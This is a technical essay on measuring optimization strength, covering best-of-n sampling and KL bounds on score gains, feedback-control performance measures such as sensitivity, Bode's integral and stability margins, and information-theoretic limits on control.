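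Going from 16 drafts to 1,000 adds 4.07 nats in every row. It raises the expected maximum by 0.2 standard deviations if the scores are uniform and by 11.7 if they follow the power law. At n = 16 the power law still gives a smaller improvement than the exponential, because its rare enormous scores inflate the standard deviation, the unit used here. Gaussian returns diminish quickly. The expected maximum of ten billion draws is about 6.45 standard deviations, only twice that of a thousand.

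By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the maximum of many draws settles into a stable shape after rescaling, that shape belongs to one of three families. One covers scores with an upper limit like the uniform's, another covers power laws, and the third, the Gumbel family, covers light tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies all three to best-of-n. In a simulation with Gaussian scores, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) found that the Gumbel shape fitted well from about n = 32. Knowing the family isn't enough to predict the improvement from n samples, because the Gaussian and the exponential are both in the Gumbel family and their gains grow at quite different rates.

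We have to measure a real scorer to know which row describes it. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, collected samples of 5,000 scores that a reward model gave to a small language model's attempts at competition mathematics. The bulk of the scores was often lopsided, but the upper tail closely followed a Gaussian. The gain from a large n can therefore be predicted from far fewer samples, by fitting a Gaussian to, say, the top few percent of the scores and calculating the expected maximum from that fit.

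Li and colleagues also use these forecasts to allocate samples better than best-of-n does. Their algorithm writes several openings, completes each a few times, predicts which opening is most promising, and uses the remaining budget on that one. They prove that, under their assumptions, best-of-n would need a polynomially larger budget to reach the same expected score. The number of samples alone therefore can't limit what an optimizer achieves, because the result also depends on how the optimizer uses them.

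### A ceiling on the gain per nat

The improvement has a limit if we count nats instead of samples. For Gaussian scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, any method that moves the distribution of outcomes by $K$ nats raises the average score by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let $Q$ be the baseline distribution, $P$ the optimized one and $K=\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$. Take any function $f$ of the outcome, multiply the baseline probability of each outcome by $e^{f}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Call the result $Q_f$. A KL divergence is never negative, so

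$$0\le \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q_f)=\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)-\mathbb{E}_P[f]+\ln\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{f}].$$

Rearranging gives the Donsker–Varadhan inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f]\le K+\ln\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{f}].$$

It limits how high the average of $f$ can go under $P$, using only the divergence and the behaviour of $f$ under the baseline. Now let $r$ be the score, $\mu$ its baseline average, and $f=t(r-\mu)$ for some positive number $t$. For Gaussian scores, $\ln\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{t(r-\mu)}]=t^2\sigma^2/2$. Substituting this and dividing by $t$ gives

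$$\mathbb{E}_P[r]-\mu\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every positive $t$, so we can choose the $t$ that minimizes the right-hand side. That is $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where the two terms are equal and add up to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The argument also works for scores that aren't exactly Gaussian, as long as $\ln\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{t(r-\mu)}]$ is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$, a condition called **sub-Gaussian**. Any score with a limited range meets it if we set $\sigma$ to half the range, though for marks out of 100 this gives $\sigma=50$ and a very loose bound. Mroueh derived the bound both for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning under a KL limit, and pointed out that no better algorithm can exceed it, because it depends only on the divergence and the tail of the baseline scores. The short proof above follows *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri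 and Farias, 2026), which adds a second bound set by the amount of preference data and tests the combination experimentally.

The limit on improvement is higher when the scores have heavier tails. If the scores are exponential, $\ln\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{t(r-\mu)}]$ is larger than for normal scores, and the limit at $K = 1.835$ nats rises from 1.92 standard deviations to 3.29. For large $K$, the limit grows in proportion to $K$ instead of $\sqrt{K}$.

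For a power law, $\mathbb{E}_Q[e^{tr}]$ is infinite and there is no ceiling at all. Suppose that one time in a thousand an optimizer replaces its ordinary draw with one that scores above a million. With the power law in the table, this moves the distribution by at most 0.042 nats and raises the average score by about 1,500. Finding such a draw by sampling would take around $10^{18}$ attempts, but KL divergence measures only how far the distribution moved, and it hardly moved. (This becomes a danger when the heavy tail is in the errors of a proxy.)

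### The same ceiling for a controller

The proof doesn't assume that selection produced $P$, so $P$ can be the distribution of outcomes from any process. The inequality therefore also limits a controller, provided we measure $K$ and $\sigma$ against that controller's own baseline.

The thermostat shifted the distribution of the room's temperature by 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, from the stuck-heater baseline. Let the score of a temperature be minus its distance from 20 °C. With the heater stuck, this distance averages 2.1 degrees and has a standard deviation of 1.35. The sub-Gaussian condition holds for positive $t$, and the proof uses only positive $t$. A shift of 1.39 nats can therefore reduce the average distance by at most $1.35\times\sqrt{2\times1.39}\approx2.2$ degrees. This bound is true but useless, since even perfect control could reduce the average distance by only 2.1 degrees.

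We get a sharper limit by replacing the Gaussian formula with the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, applied to the room's actual distribution of errors. The lowest possible average error at 1.39 nats is then 0.37 degrees, a reduction of 1.76 degrees from the baseline. The thermostat's average error is 0.5 degrees, a reduction of 1.63, or about 92% of the maximum. The inequality doesn't determine whether a real heater could get closer to the limit, which depends on the heater and the walls. The percentage would change if the baseline were a heater stuck on a different setting.

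### What reaches the ceiling

The proof also shows how to reach the limit. The first inequality is an equality only when $P = Q_f$, so the best possible distribution is the tilted one that soft best-of-n approaches, with $t$ in place of $1/T$. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that this distribution is the unique optimum for a given KL limit, whatever the scores are.

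Tilting a Gaussian score distribution, which means multiplying its density by $e^{tr}$, moves its centre up by $t\sigma^2$ and leaves its width unchanged, as completing the square shows. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal width is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma^2$, so a divergence of $K$ nats corresponds to a shift of exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

Suppose single drafts average 60 marks with a standard deviation of 10. Best-of-16 raises the average to 77.7, while a tilted distribution with the same divergence of 1.835 nats would average 79.2. Best-of-16 therefore gains 1.77 standard deviations out of a possible 1.92, or about 92%. The figure is 91% for two drafts, 94% for a thousand and 97% for ten billion, and it approaches 100% very slowly.

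The missing 8% arises because best-of-16 also changes the shape of the distribution. Tilting could have raised the average to 77.7 with 1.56 nats. Best-of-16 uses another 0.28 nats, mainly to make the distribution narrower. The winners' marks have a standard deviation of about 5.4, compared with 10 for single drafts. More consistent letters may be worth having, but the narrowing doesn't raise the average.

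Threshold sampling changes the shape even more, because it cuts off everything below the pass mark. With a threshold that gives the same 1.835 nats, it gains 1.52 standard deviations, or 79% of the ceiling. With a threshold at the top sixteenth, it gains 1.97 for an average of sixteen drafts, which beats best-of-16 but uses 2.77 nats. Best-of-16 still gets the highest average from the scorer that any rule can get from the same fixed set of drafts, a fact that *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* uses in one of its proofs. Threshold sampling does better for the same average number of drafts because it can stop early if a draft passes and continue if none has.

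How close best-of-n gets to the limit also depends on the tail of the score distribution. With exponential scores, best-of-16 achieves 72% of the largest improvement possible at its divergence of 1.835 nats, and best-of-1,000 achieves 80% of its own limit. With uniform scores, best-of-16 achieves more than 99.9%. The uniform result applies to win rates under any continuous scorer, because quantiles are always uniform and the win rate is the winner's average quantile. Best-of-16 beats a fresh draft 94.12% of the time, and no method with the same divergence could exceed 94.13%. Replacing best-of-n with another method at the same divergence could therefore barely improve win rates, but it might improve average scores a good deal when the scores have a long tail.

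*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that, for continuous scores without ties, best-of-n gives exactly the tilted distribution if and only if the scores have a hard upper limit and the shortfall from it is exponentially distributed. Suppose drafts fall short of a perfect 100 by 8 marks on average, with an exponential distribution. The best of sixteen drafts has the smallest of the sixteen shortfalls, which is also exponential, with an average of half a mark. Tilting an exponential shortfall also gives a smaller exponential shortfall, so the right amount of tilt produces the same distribution of letters. The gain is 7.5 marks, or 0.94 standard deviations, and no method can gain more for such scores at 1.835 nats.

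### Long outputs

Yang and colleagues wanted to explain why best-of-n competes so well with reinforcement learning, which is much more elaborate and aims directly at the best trade-off between score and divergence. They studied a simplified language model that draws each of its $m$ tokens (words or pieces of words) independently from the same distribution, and they scored each output by adding up its tokens' scores. They set the number of samples to $n=e^{m\delta}$, which limits best-of-n's divergence from the original model to $\delta$ nats per token. As $m$ increases, the average score per token approaches that of the tilted distribution with the same limit, and the KL divergence between the best-of-n and tilted distributions, divided by $m$, goes to zero.

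To see why, suppose each output is 100 flips of a fair coin, scored by the number of heads. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has a divergence of 0.082 nats per flip from a fair one, or 8.2 nats over 100 flips. By large-deviation theory, a fair coin produces 70 heads in 100 flips with a probability of very roughly $e^{-8.2}$, so about $e^{8.2}$, or 3,700, samples should be enough to find such a sequence. The tilted distribution with a divergence of 8.2 nats is 100 flips of the 70% coin, which also gives about 70 heads. The best of n samples therefore scores about as high as a typical sample from a distribution tilted by $\ln n$ nats.

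The rough estimate omits a factor that matters at this length. The best of 3,700 sequences averages about 68 heads, a gain of 18, compared with 20 from tilting. The factor grows more slowly than the exponential, so it becomes unimportant in very long sequences.

Yang and colleagues also prove that if a method stays within the KL limit and its average score is $\varepsilon$ below the optimum, its divergence from the tilted distribution is at most $t\varepsilon$. For best-of-16 with Gaussian scores, this bound is $1.92\times0.15$, or 0.29 nats. In their numerical tests with randomly generated models and scores, the divergence never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000 when there were more than 1,000 possible outputs, and it stayed below 0.5 when there were fewer than ten.

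Independent tokens are a poor model of language, since each word depends on the words before it. In October 2026, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extended the result to Markov sources, in which the probability of the next token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. The score is now a sum over neighbouring contexts, so it can penalize features such as a repeated phrase. Best-of-n again approaches the tilted distribution, as measured by divergence per token. The theorem still doesn't cover scores that depend on the letter as a whole, such as whether its argument is coherent.

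The theorems also support everyday best-of-n less than they may seem to. They allow the total divergence between the two distributions to keep growing with length, as long as it grows more slowly than the length itself. They also require the number of samples to grow exponentially with length. For 70% heads in 1,000 flips instead of 100, the formula gives more than $10^{35}$ samples. Mroueh offers a bound for finite n when the scores have a limited range, but it includes the exponential of the range times the strength of the tilt. For uniform scores and sixteen drafts, the bound is about $10^{20}$ nats, while the true divergence is 0.62.

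In practice, people fix n at about 16 and allow letters of any length. If the total score is a sum of many small and mostly unrelated contributions, the central limit theorem makes it nearly Gaussian, and the earlier calculation applies. Best-of-16 then stays at about 92% of the best possible gain for its divergence, and making the letters longer doesn't bring it closer to 100%.

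## How do engineers measure the strength of feedback control?

Control engineers usually judge a thermostat by how much of an outside disturbance still reaches the room. The thermostat in the earlier sections switched its heater on or off, but the arithmetic is simpler with **proportional feedback**, where the heater's output grows in proportion to the error. Suppose cold weather would leave the room 10 degrees below target, and the heater adds 9 degrees of warmth for every degree of error at the sensor. The 9 is the **loop gain**, $L$: the correction that one degree of error produces, once its effect has passed through the heater and the room and back to the sensor. The remaining error $e$ is the original 10 degrees minus the heater's contribution, so $e=10-9e$, and the room settles 1 degree below target. In general, a disturbance $d$ leaves an error of

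$$e=\frac{d}{1+L}.$$

Some error always remains, because this heater runs only when there is an error. Many controllers therefore add a term that grows as long as any error persists, which removes steady errors.

The formula also applies to people. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, had volunteers use a control stick to hold a bar of light still on a screen while a computer pushed it up and down at random. He estimated their loop gain at 30 or more. A gain of 30 leaves about 3% of the disturbance.

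### Are 20 decibels the same as 3.32 bits?

The thermostat reduces the disturbance tenfold. Engineers also write this ratio as 20 decibels, which is 20 times its base-10 logarithm. Its base-2 logarithm is 3.32, but this can't be read as 3.32 bits without a probability distribution, which the ratio doesn't provide.

Suppose that disturbances alone would leave the room equally likely to be at any temperature from 10 degrees below the target to 10 degrees above it, and that the heater can also cool. The thermostat keeps the room within 1 degree of the target, where an uncontrolled room would be a tenth of the time. The KL divergence of the controlled temperature distribution from the uncontrolled one is then exactly $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits. If the disturbances instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the KL divergence with the same thermostat is 2.61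 bits.

Entropy falls by 3.32 bits in both cases, since shrinking any continuous quantity tenfold lowers its entropy by $\log_2 10$. But if the disturbance is always exactly 10 degrees, there is no uncertainty to remove. Entropy doesn't fall at all, even though the room is 9 degrees warmer. So "3.32 bits" is safe as a name for a logarithm, and it measures a fall in uncertainty only if the disturbance varies. (How many bits the sensor has to supply is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

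The figure also assumes that the thermostat shrinks every disturbance by the same factor, and no real thermostat does.

### Gain and delay

The error formula describes where the room settles, if it settles. Suppose the thermostat takes a reading, immediately changes the heater to the setting determined by the gain, and waits for the room to respond before taking the next reading. An error of 10 degrees produces 90 degrees of warming, which leaves the room 80 degrees too hot. The next setting is 720 degrees of cooling, and the errors keep growing.

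Powers showed that a step-by-step loop like this settles only if the gain is below 1 or the output moves just part of the way to its new setting each time. With a gain of 9, moving a tenth of the way takes the heater to the correct 9 degrees of warming in one step. Moving a fifth of the way makes it alternate between 0 and 18 degrees forever, and moving any further makes the swings grow. The best fraction is $1/(1+L)$, and the loop settles only below twice that fraction, so a loop with more gain has to correct more gradually.

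Real rooms and heaters have delays of their own, and the harm a delay does depends on how fast the disturbance changes. Engineers therefore split a disturbance into regular waves and ask what the loop does to each frequency $\omega$. The loop gain becomes a complex number, $L(j\omega)$, which records both how strong the correction is and how late it arrives. (Engineers write $j$ for the square root of −1.) The **sensitivity function** and its complement are

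$$S=\frac{1}{1+L},\qquad T=\frac{L}{1+L},\qquad S+T=1.$$

The size of $S$ is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at a given frequency. $T$ describes how closely the room follows a change in the target and how much of the sensor's error reaches the room. With a constant gain of 9, $S$ is 0.1 and $T$ is 0.9. *Limitations for SISO systems*, a chapter on controllers with one input and one output, lists $S+T=1$ as the first limitation on what a controller can achieve, because no loop can make both $S$ and $T$ small at the same frequency.

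Both $S$ and $T$ can be large, however. If the correction comes back at half strength and half a cycle late, $L$ is −0.5, $S$ is 2 and $T$ is −1. The heater then adds heat when the room is already too warm, and the temperature swings are twice as large as with no control.

Suppose the room has a time constant of one hour and the sensor has a time constant of six minutes. This means that one hour after a change in heating, the room has moved 63% of the way to its new temperature. The table shows the size of $S$ for this thermostat with gains of 9 and 99.

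| Period of the disturbance | Gain 9 | Gain 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 hours | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 30 minutes | 1.35 | 0.24 |
| 12 minutes | 1.09 | 3.00 |

The higher gain is ten times better at countering the daily cycle of warm afternoons and cold nights. But if someone opens a door every twelve minutes, the higher gain triples the effect on the room.

### Bode's integral

No choice of gain could have avoided this amplification. Hendrik Bode, an engineer who studied feedback amplifiers, found that for a broad class of loops

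$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = 0.$$

The logarithm is negative where feedback shrinks disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. If we plot it against frequency on a linear scale, as *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) does, the area below zero exactly equals the area above it. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the curve down in one place makes it rise in another.

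It also creates a problem for measuring control in bits, as in the previous example. If a tenfold reduction at one frequency counts as 3.32 bits, then a doubling at another frequency should count as −1 bit, and the total over all frequencies is zero. This total is the same for the thermostats with gains of 9 and 99 and for a heater with its controller unplugged.

The result requires the loop gain to fall off faster than $1/\omega$ at high frequencies. In *Lecture 16*, Frazzoli (2011) proves it by integrating the logarithm around a huge semicircle in the complex plane, where the curved part contributes nothing under this condition. If the gain falls off only as $\kappa/\omega$, the curved part contributes and the total for a stable system is $-\kappa\pi/2$. A thermostat with a perfect, instantaneous sensor is one such exception. For a gain of 9 and a room with a one-hour time constant, $\kappa$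 is 9 and the size of $S$ stays below 1 at every frequency. Adding the sensor's six-minute lag makes the gain fall off faster, and the total rises to zero. Every physical sensor and heater has some lag, so the exception is of little practical help.

The integral is larger for unstable systems. A room left alone drifts toward the outdoor temperature and stops there, but a broomstick balanced on a hand falls faster the further it tips. If small deviations in an uncontrolled system grow as $e^{pt}$, the integral equals $\pi p$ instead of zero. With several unstable modes, it equals the sum of these terms. Chen concludes in *Principles of feedback design* that any controller for such a system must amplify some disturbances.

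Stein (2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture called *Respect the Unstable*, compares the control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it. Stein argued that spreading the dirt thinly over a wide range of high frequencies would require the loop to behave in a precisely known way over that whole range, and hardware doesn't. Above some frequency, which he called the available bandwidth, engineers can only make sure that the gain drops off quickly, so nearly all of the dirt has to fit below that frequency.

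This explains why short sticks are hard to balance. For a stick of length $\ell$ with its weight at the top, $p=\sqrt{g/\ell}$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. Stein estimated a person's available bandwidth at about 2 cycles per second, or 12.6 radians per second. If the person spreads the amplification evenly below that frequency, Bode's integral gives a sensitivity of $e^{\pi p/12.6}$, which is 2.2 for a one-metre stick and about 12 for a ten-centimetre one. At a sensitivity of 12, a slight error in the person's reactions is enough to make the stick fall.

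Stein's main case was the X-29, an experimental airplane with forward-swept wings, whose nose would pitch away from level with $p$ as high as 6 per second. Bending of the airframe and the sampling rate of the computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. Stein assumed a sensitivity that rises in proportion to frequency up to 3 radians per second and then stays flat up to 40. Bode's integral fixes the height of the flat part:

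$$\ln|S|_{\text{peak}}=\frac{\pi\times 6+3}{40}\approx 0.55.$$

The peak is therefore about 1.7 (Stein gives 1.75). A stable airplane with the same hardware and requirements would have a peak of only 1.08. Several design teams worked on the X-29 and none found a controller that met the usual military safety margins, so the airplane flew under a special exemption. A poor score for its controller would mostly have measured how hard the airplane was to control.

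### Variance depends on the disturbance

To reduce the whole curve of $S$ to one number, we need to know how strong the disturbance is at each frequency. This is its **spectrum**, $\Phi_d(\omega)$. The variance of the controlled temperature is

$$V=\frac1\pi\int_0^\infty |S(j\omega)|^2\,\Phi_d(\omega)\,d\omega,$$

and the **variance ratio** divides the variance without control by this figure. Against the daily cycle alone, the thermostat with a gain of 9 has a variance ratio of 93 and the one with a gain of 99 has a ratio of about 9,350. Now suppose that only 99% of the variance comes from the daily cycle and 1% comes from the door that opens every twelve minutes. The ratios become 45 and 11, and the ranking has reversed. A variance ratio without a stated spectrum therefore can't tell us which thermostat is better, even if the two figures come from the same room in different weeks.

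When the spectrum is known, the variance ratio can show that something is under control even when no one knows the target, which average error can't do. The psychologist Richard Marken demonstrates this with an online tracking game, Mindreadings' *Nature of Control*, which reports both the ratio (under the name "stability") and the root-mean-square error. A player who deliberately holds the cursor an inch to the right of its mark gets a large error, as if control were poor, but also a high stability. Like the fall in entropy, the variance ratio therefore can't show whether a thermostat is holding the wrong temperature.

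Powers had introduced a related measure, the **stability factor**, for exactly this purpose. His perceptual control theory holds that behaviour is a means of controlling what an organism perceives, so he needed a test for which perception someone is controlling. The factor compares the expected variance of a quantity with its observed variance:

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{expected}}}{V_{\text{observed}}}}.$$

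The factor is 0 if there is no control, negative if behaviour stabilizes the quantity, and positive if behaviour makes it less stable. In one experiment, Powers showed people four cursors, each with its own random disturbance, and gave them a single stick that moved all four at once. Each person chose one cursor to hold still. The factor for that cursor was typically −4 to −9, so its standard deviation was between a fifth and a tenth of the expected standard deviation. For the other three, the factor ranged from −1 to +1 in short runs and was close to 0 in ten-minute runs. Covering the chosen cursor with cardboard destroyed the control, but covering the others made no difference.

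Marken's and Powers's measures look alike but calculate the expected variance differently. Marken uses the variance the cursor would have had if the player had done nothing. Powers adds the variances due to the disturbance and to the stick, treating the two as unrelated. If the player waves the stick at random, moving the cursor as strongly as the disturbance does, the cursor's variance doubles. Marken's measure is then 0.5, below the 1 that means no control, because the player made matters worse. Powers's is 0, which means no control on his scale, because the player's movements had nothing to do with the disturbance.

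Both measures require an active disturbance. A thermostat in a sealed room where the temperature never varies has no variation to reduce, so its score can't be used to predict how well it would control the temperature on a cold night. What counts as a good score depends on the task. In Mindreadings' *Behavioral Control*, where the player is a sheepdog that has to keep a stray sheep near a moving herd, a stability above 2 is good, but it would be very poor for the people in Powers's experiment.

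### The worst frequency

If the disturbance's spectrum is unknown, engineers can use the worst case. The **H-infinity norm** of $S$ is its largest magnitude at any frequency, and it is an upper bound on how much the loop can amplify any disturbance. It is 1.35 for the thermostat with a gain of 9 and 3.06 for the one with a gain of 99.

By peak sensitivity alone, an unplugged controller scores better than any working controller of the usual kind. Its sensitivity $S$ is exactly 1 at every frequency, while Bode's integral implies that the working controller's sensitivity exceeds 1 at some frequency. Engineers therefore multiply $S$ by a weight that is large at the frequencies where they want strong suppression, and minimize the peak of the product. For example, with a weight of 10 for slow disturbances, a peak of 1 means that the controller reduces them at least tenfold.

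The weights put the designer's assumptions about disturbances back into the measure, and those assumptions don't have to be realistic. The X-29 teams used automated design tools that work from such weights. Stein complained that the tools hid the basic difficulty, so the teams discovered only late in the process that the airplane was almost too unstable to control.

### The price of effort

None of the measures so far includes the fuel a controller uses. A **quadratic cost** adds the average squared error to the average squared control action, with the latter multiplied by a chosen weight. Engineers can often calculate the controller that minimizes this total. Dividing a controller's cost by the minimum shows how far it is from the best possible.

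Suppose the weather shifts a well-insulated room's temperature each hour by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the shift lasts until the thermostat corrects it. Each hour, the thermostat corrects a fixed fraction of the present error. If a squared degree of correction carries the same penalty as a squared degree of error, the best fraction is 0.618, which gives an average total penalty of 1.618 per hour. Correcting the whole error gives 2, or 24% more. If the penalty on corrections is ten times smaller, correcting the whole error gives a total penalty within 1% of the minimum, while correcting 0.618 of it gives one 11% above the minimum.

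The ratio is a good measure of design because it adjusts for the difficulty of the controller's job. For the same reason, it doesn't measure what the controller achieves. An X-29 controller could be optimal and still leave the pilot with a barely controllable airplane, while a crude thermostat in a room whose temperature is easy to control could keep everyone comfortable even with its cost function at twice the minimum.

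### Speed and safety margins

Engineers rarely rely on only one of these figures. In *Requirements*, Bernhardsson and Åström recommend tuning the main settings of a standard industrial controller for disturbances, robustness and sensor noise together, then using a separate setting to adjust its response to a new target.

Engineers usually measure the response to a sudden change by its **settling time**, the time until the output stays within a small band, often 2%, around its final value. In the two example thermostats, the oscillation after a disturbance shrinks to 2% of its starting size in the same time, about 43 minutes. The higher gain makes the temperature oscillate faster, but the oscillations don't die away sooner. Settling time doesn't show that one thermostat ends up ten times closer to the target, because it is based on distance from the final temperature rather than the desired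 one.

**Stability margins** measure how far the loop could depart from the engineer's model before its oscillations stopped dying away. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that would stop them dying away. It is 62° for the first thermostat, which has a gain of 9, and 20° for the second, which has a gain of 99. These margins correspond to 9 minutes of extra delay for the first and 41 seconds for the second. The peak of $S$ guarantees a phase margin of at least $2\arcsin(1/(2|S|_{\text{peak}}))$, or 43° and 19° for the two thermostats. The gain margin, the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop became unstable, is infinite for both because two simple lags never quite delay a wave by half a cycle. An engineer who checked only the gain margin would therefore miss how little extra delay the second thermostat can tolerate.

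An unplugged thermostat tolerates any delay at all, so a margin has to accompany a measure of performance and can't replace one.

These calculations also assume that the loop responds to large disturbances in the same way as small ones. Suppose the heater in our first example can add at most 15 degrees. A 10-degree cold spell still leaves an error of 1 degree, but a 30-degree one leaves 15 degrees instead of the 3 that the formula predicts. In an unstable system, such limits can cause a complete loss of control. When Stein simulated the X-29 with a limit on how fast its control surfaces could move, it responded normally to small commands. Larger commands reached the limit, and a very small increase beyond that point sent it out of control.

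## How much must a controller observe to achieve its result?

To counter a disturbance, a controller needs a suitable response and enough information to choose it. Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns the range of available responses. Suppose eight kinds of weather can disturb a house's temperature, and the heating system has four settings. At least two kinds of weather must then share a setting. If any given setting produces a different temperature in each kind of weather, the house will have at least two temperatures over the year, however the settings are assigned.

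The general form of the law, as Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it, is

$$V(E)\ge V(D)-V(R)-K.$$

Variety, $V$, is here the logarithm of the number of possibilities. $D$ stands for the disturbances, $R$ for the regulator's responses, $E$ for the quantity it regulates, and $K$ for the variety that passive buffering removes. The house faces eight kinds of weather (3 bits) and has four settings (2 bits), so at least 1 bit of variety remains in its temperature. Insulation thick enough to make the eight kinds of weather feel like four would make $K$ equal to 1 bit and lower that minimum to zero.

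The law assumes the regulator picks the right response. A heating system that chose among its four settings at random would also have 2 bits of variety, but would only make the temperature less predictable. We therefore need a limit that depends on what the controller observes.

### Entropy and information

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, found such a limit. Let $X$ be the state of a system, $C$ the controller's action and $X'$ the state afterwards. An **open-loop** controller chooses $C$ without any information about $X$, and a **closed-loop** controller lets $C$ depend on $X$ through a sensor. For either kind,

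$$H(X)-H(X')\le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}+I(X;C).$$

The left side is the fall in entropy. The first term on the right is the largest fall that any open-loop controller could produce, and the second is the mutual information between the state and the action. Each bit of observation therefore raises the limit on entropy reduction by one bit.

The proof in Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, treats a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop ones. Consider only the occasions on which the controller takes a particular action $c$. On those occasions the state has some distribution $p(x\mid c)$, and the controller does the same thing to every state in it, just as an open-loop controller would. The action can't reduce the entropy of that group by more than the open-loop maximum, so

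$$H(X'\mid c)\ge H(X\mid c)-\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}.$$

Averaging over all the actions gives the same inequality for $H(X'\mid C)$ and $H(X\mid C)$. Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the final state, so $H(X')$ is at least $H(X'\mid C)$. Substituting this and subtracting both sides from $H(X)$ gives

$$H(X)-H(X')\le H(X)-H(X\mid C)+\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max},$$

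and $H(X)-H(X\mid C)$ is the mutual information.

Ashby's inequality follows from the bound with mutual information. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the actions, $H(C)$, so the final entropy is at least $H(X)-H(C)-\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$. Here $H(C)$ corresponds to the regulator's variety and the open-loop maximum to buffering. The version with mutual information is stronger because actions chosen at random don't add to mutual information.

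The simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, with a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it. Without a sensor, the controller can't reduce the switch's one bit of entropy, because the odds stay 50–50 whether or not it flips the switch. A perfect sensor supplies one bit of information. The controller can then flip the switch whenever the sensor reads 1, so the switch always ends at 0 and its entropy falls by one bit. A sensor that is right nine times in ten supplies 0.53 bits, as we saw earlier. The switch then ends in the wrong position one time in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the fall again equals the information supplied.

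A controller can also waste information. Suppose the switch starts at 1 only 20% of the time, and the controller still flips it whenever the same sensor reads 1. The sensor supplies 0.36 bits, but entropy falls by only 0.25 bits, from 0.72 to 0.47. Touchette and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as its gain over open-loop control divided by the information it gathers, which is 71% here. The switch ends up in the wrong position 31% of the time after a flip but only 3% of the time after no flip. The sensor's reading therefore still carries information about the final state, and this unused information is the 0.11-bit difference.

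If the controller had a reset button that sent the switch to 0 from either position, it would need no sensor. The theorem gives the same result, because the open-loop maximum would then be 1 bit.

### Why the baseline covers every starting point

For the theorem to hold, the open-loop maximum must range over every possible starting distribution, including ones that never occur in practice.

Suppose a machine can be in its normal state or in any of 31 fault states, and each fault has its own repair code. The right code returns the machine to normal. A wrong code throws it into one of the 31 fault states at random. Today the machine has one of two faults, with equal odds. A technician who reads a one-bit indicator enters the right code and removes the full bit of uncertainty. A technician who can't see the indicator has to guess, and half the time the machine ends up in a random fault. The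 final entropy is then

$$1+\tfrac12\log_2 31\approx 3.48\text{ bits},$$

which is 2.48 bits more than at the start. Even the best blind choice therefore does 3.48 bits worse than the informed one, although the indicator supplied only 1 bit.

The theorem still holds because its baseline is the largest blind reduction from any starting distribution, including one in which the machine certainly has one particular fault. A blind technician who always enters that fault's code achieves a reduction of 0 bits there, and no other starting distribution allows a blind reduction above zero. The open-loop maximum is therefore 0 bits, and the informed technician's 1 bit is exactly at the limit. One bit of observation can improve on this maximum by at most one bit, but it can improve by much more on acting blindly from the actual starting distribution.

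### A tenfold reduction

The thermostat in the previous section narrowed a uniform range of temperatures from within 10 degrees of the target to within 1 degree, which reduced the entropy by $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits. Moving a whole temperature distribution up or down doesn't change its entropy, so a controller that can only add or remove a chosen number of degrees has an open-loop maximum of zero. It therefore needs at least 3.32 bits of observation to achieve this reduction. A sensor that shows only which of ten two-degree bands the room is in supplies exactly that much. If the controller shifts the middle of the band to the target, the room ends up within 1 degree of it.

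For normally distributed disturbances, let $P$ be the variance of the room's temperature and $N$ the variance of the sensor's own random error, also normal. The information in one reading is

$$I(X;C)=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac PN\right).$$

With a signal-to-noise ratio $P/N$ of 99, this is $\tfrac12\log_2100$, or 3.32 bits. For disturbances with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, such a sensor has errors with a standard deviation of about 1.005 degrees.

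If the controller removes the whole deviation that the sensor shows, the real deviation cancels and only the sensor's error remains. Entropy falls by $\tfrac12\log_2 99$, or 3.31 bits, slightly less than the sensor supplied. But Touchette and Lloyd found that a controller can use all the information by applying only the fraction

$$\gamma=\frac{P}{P+N}$$

of the indicated correction, which is 99% here. This leaves 1% of the original deviation and 99% of the sensor's error. Their combined variance is

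$$0.01^2\times100+0.99^2\times\frac{100}{99}=1,$$

so the standard deviation falls from 10 degrees to exactly 1. Both sides of the inequality are now 3.32 bits.

The fraction matters more with a poor sensor. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a reading still supplies half a bit. Applying the full correction gains nothing, because it replaces the room's deviation with a sensor error of the same size, but applying half of it reduces the standard deviation from 10 degrees to 7.1, a fall of half a bit.

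Engineers can't use the tenfold reduction to infer how much information a thermostat takes in. If the proportional thermostat with a gain of 9 had an exact sensor, each reading would contain infinitely many bits about the temperature, but the thermostat would still reduce the error tenfold. The remaining error would be an exact copy of the disturbance at one tenth the size, so nearly all of the information would go unused.

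### Many readings of the same room

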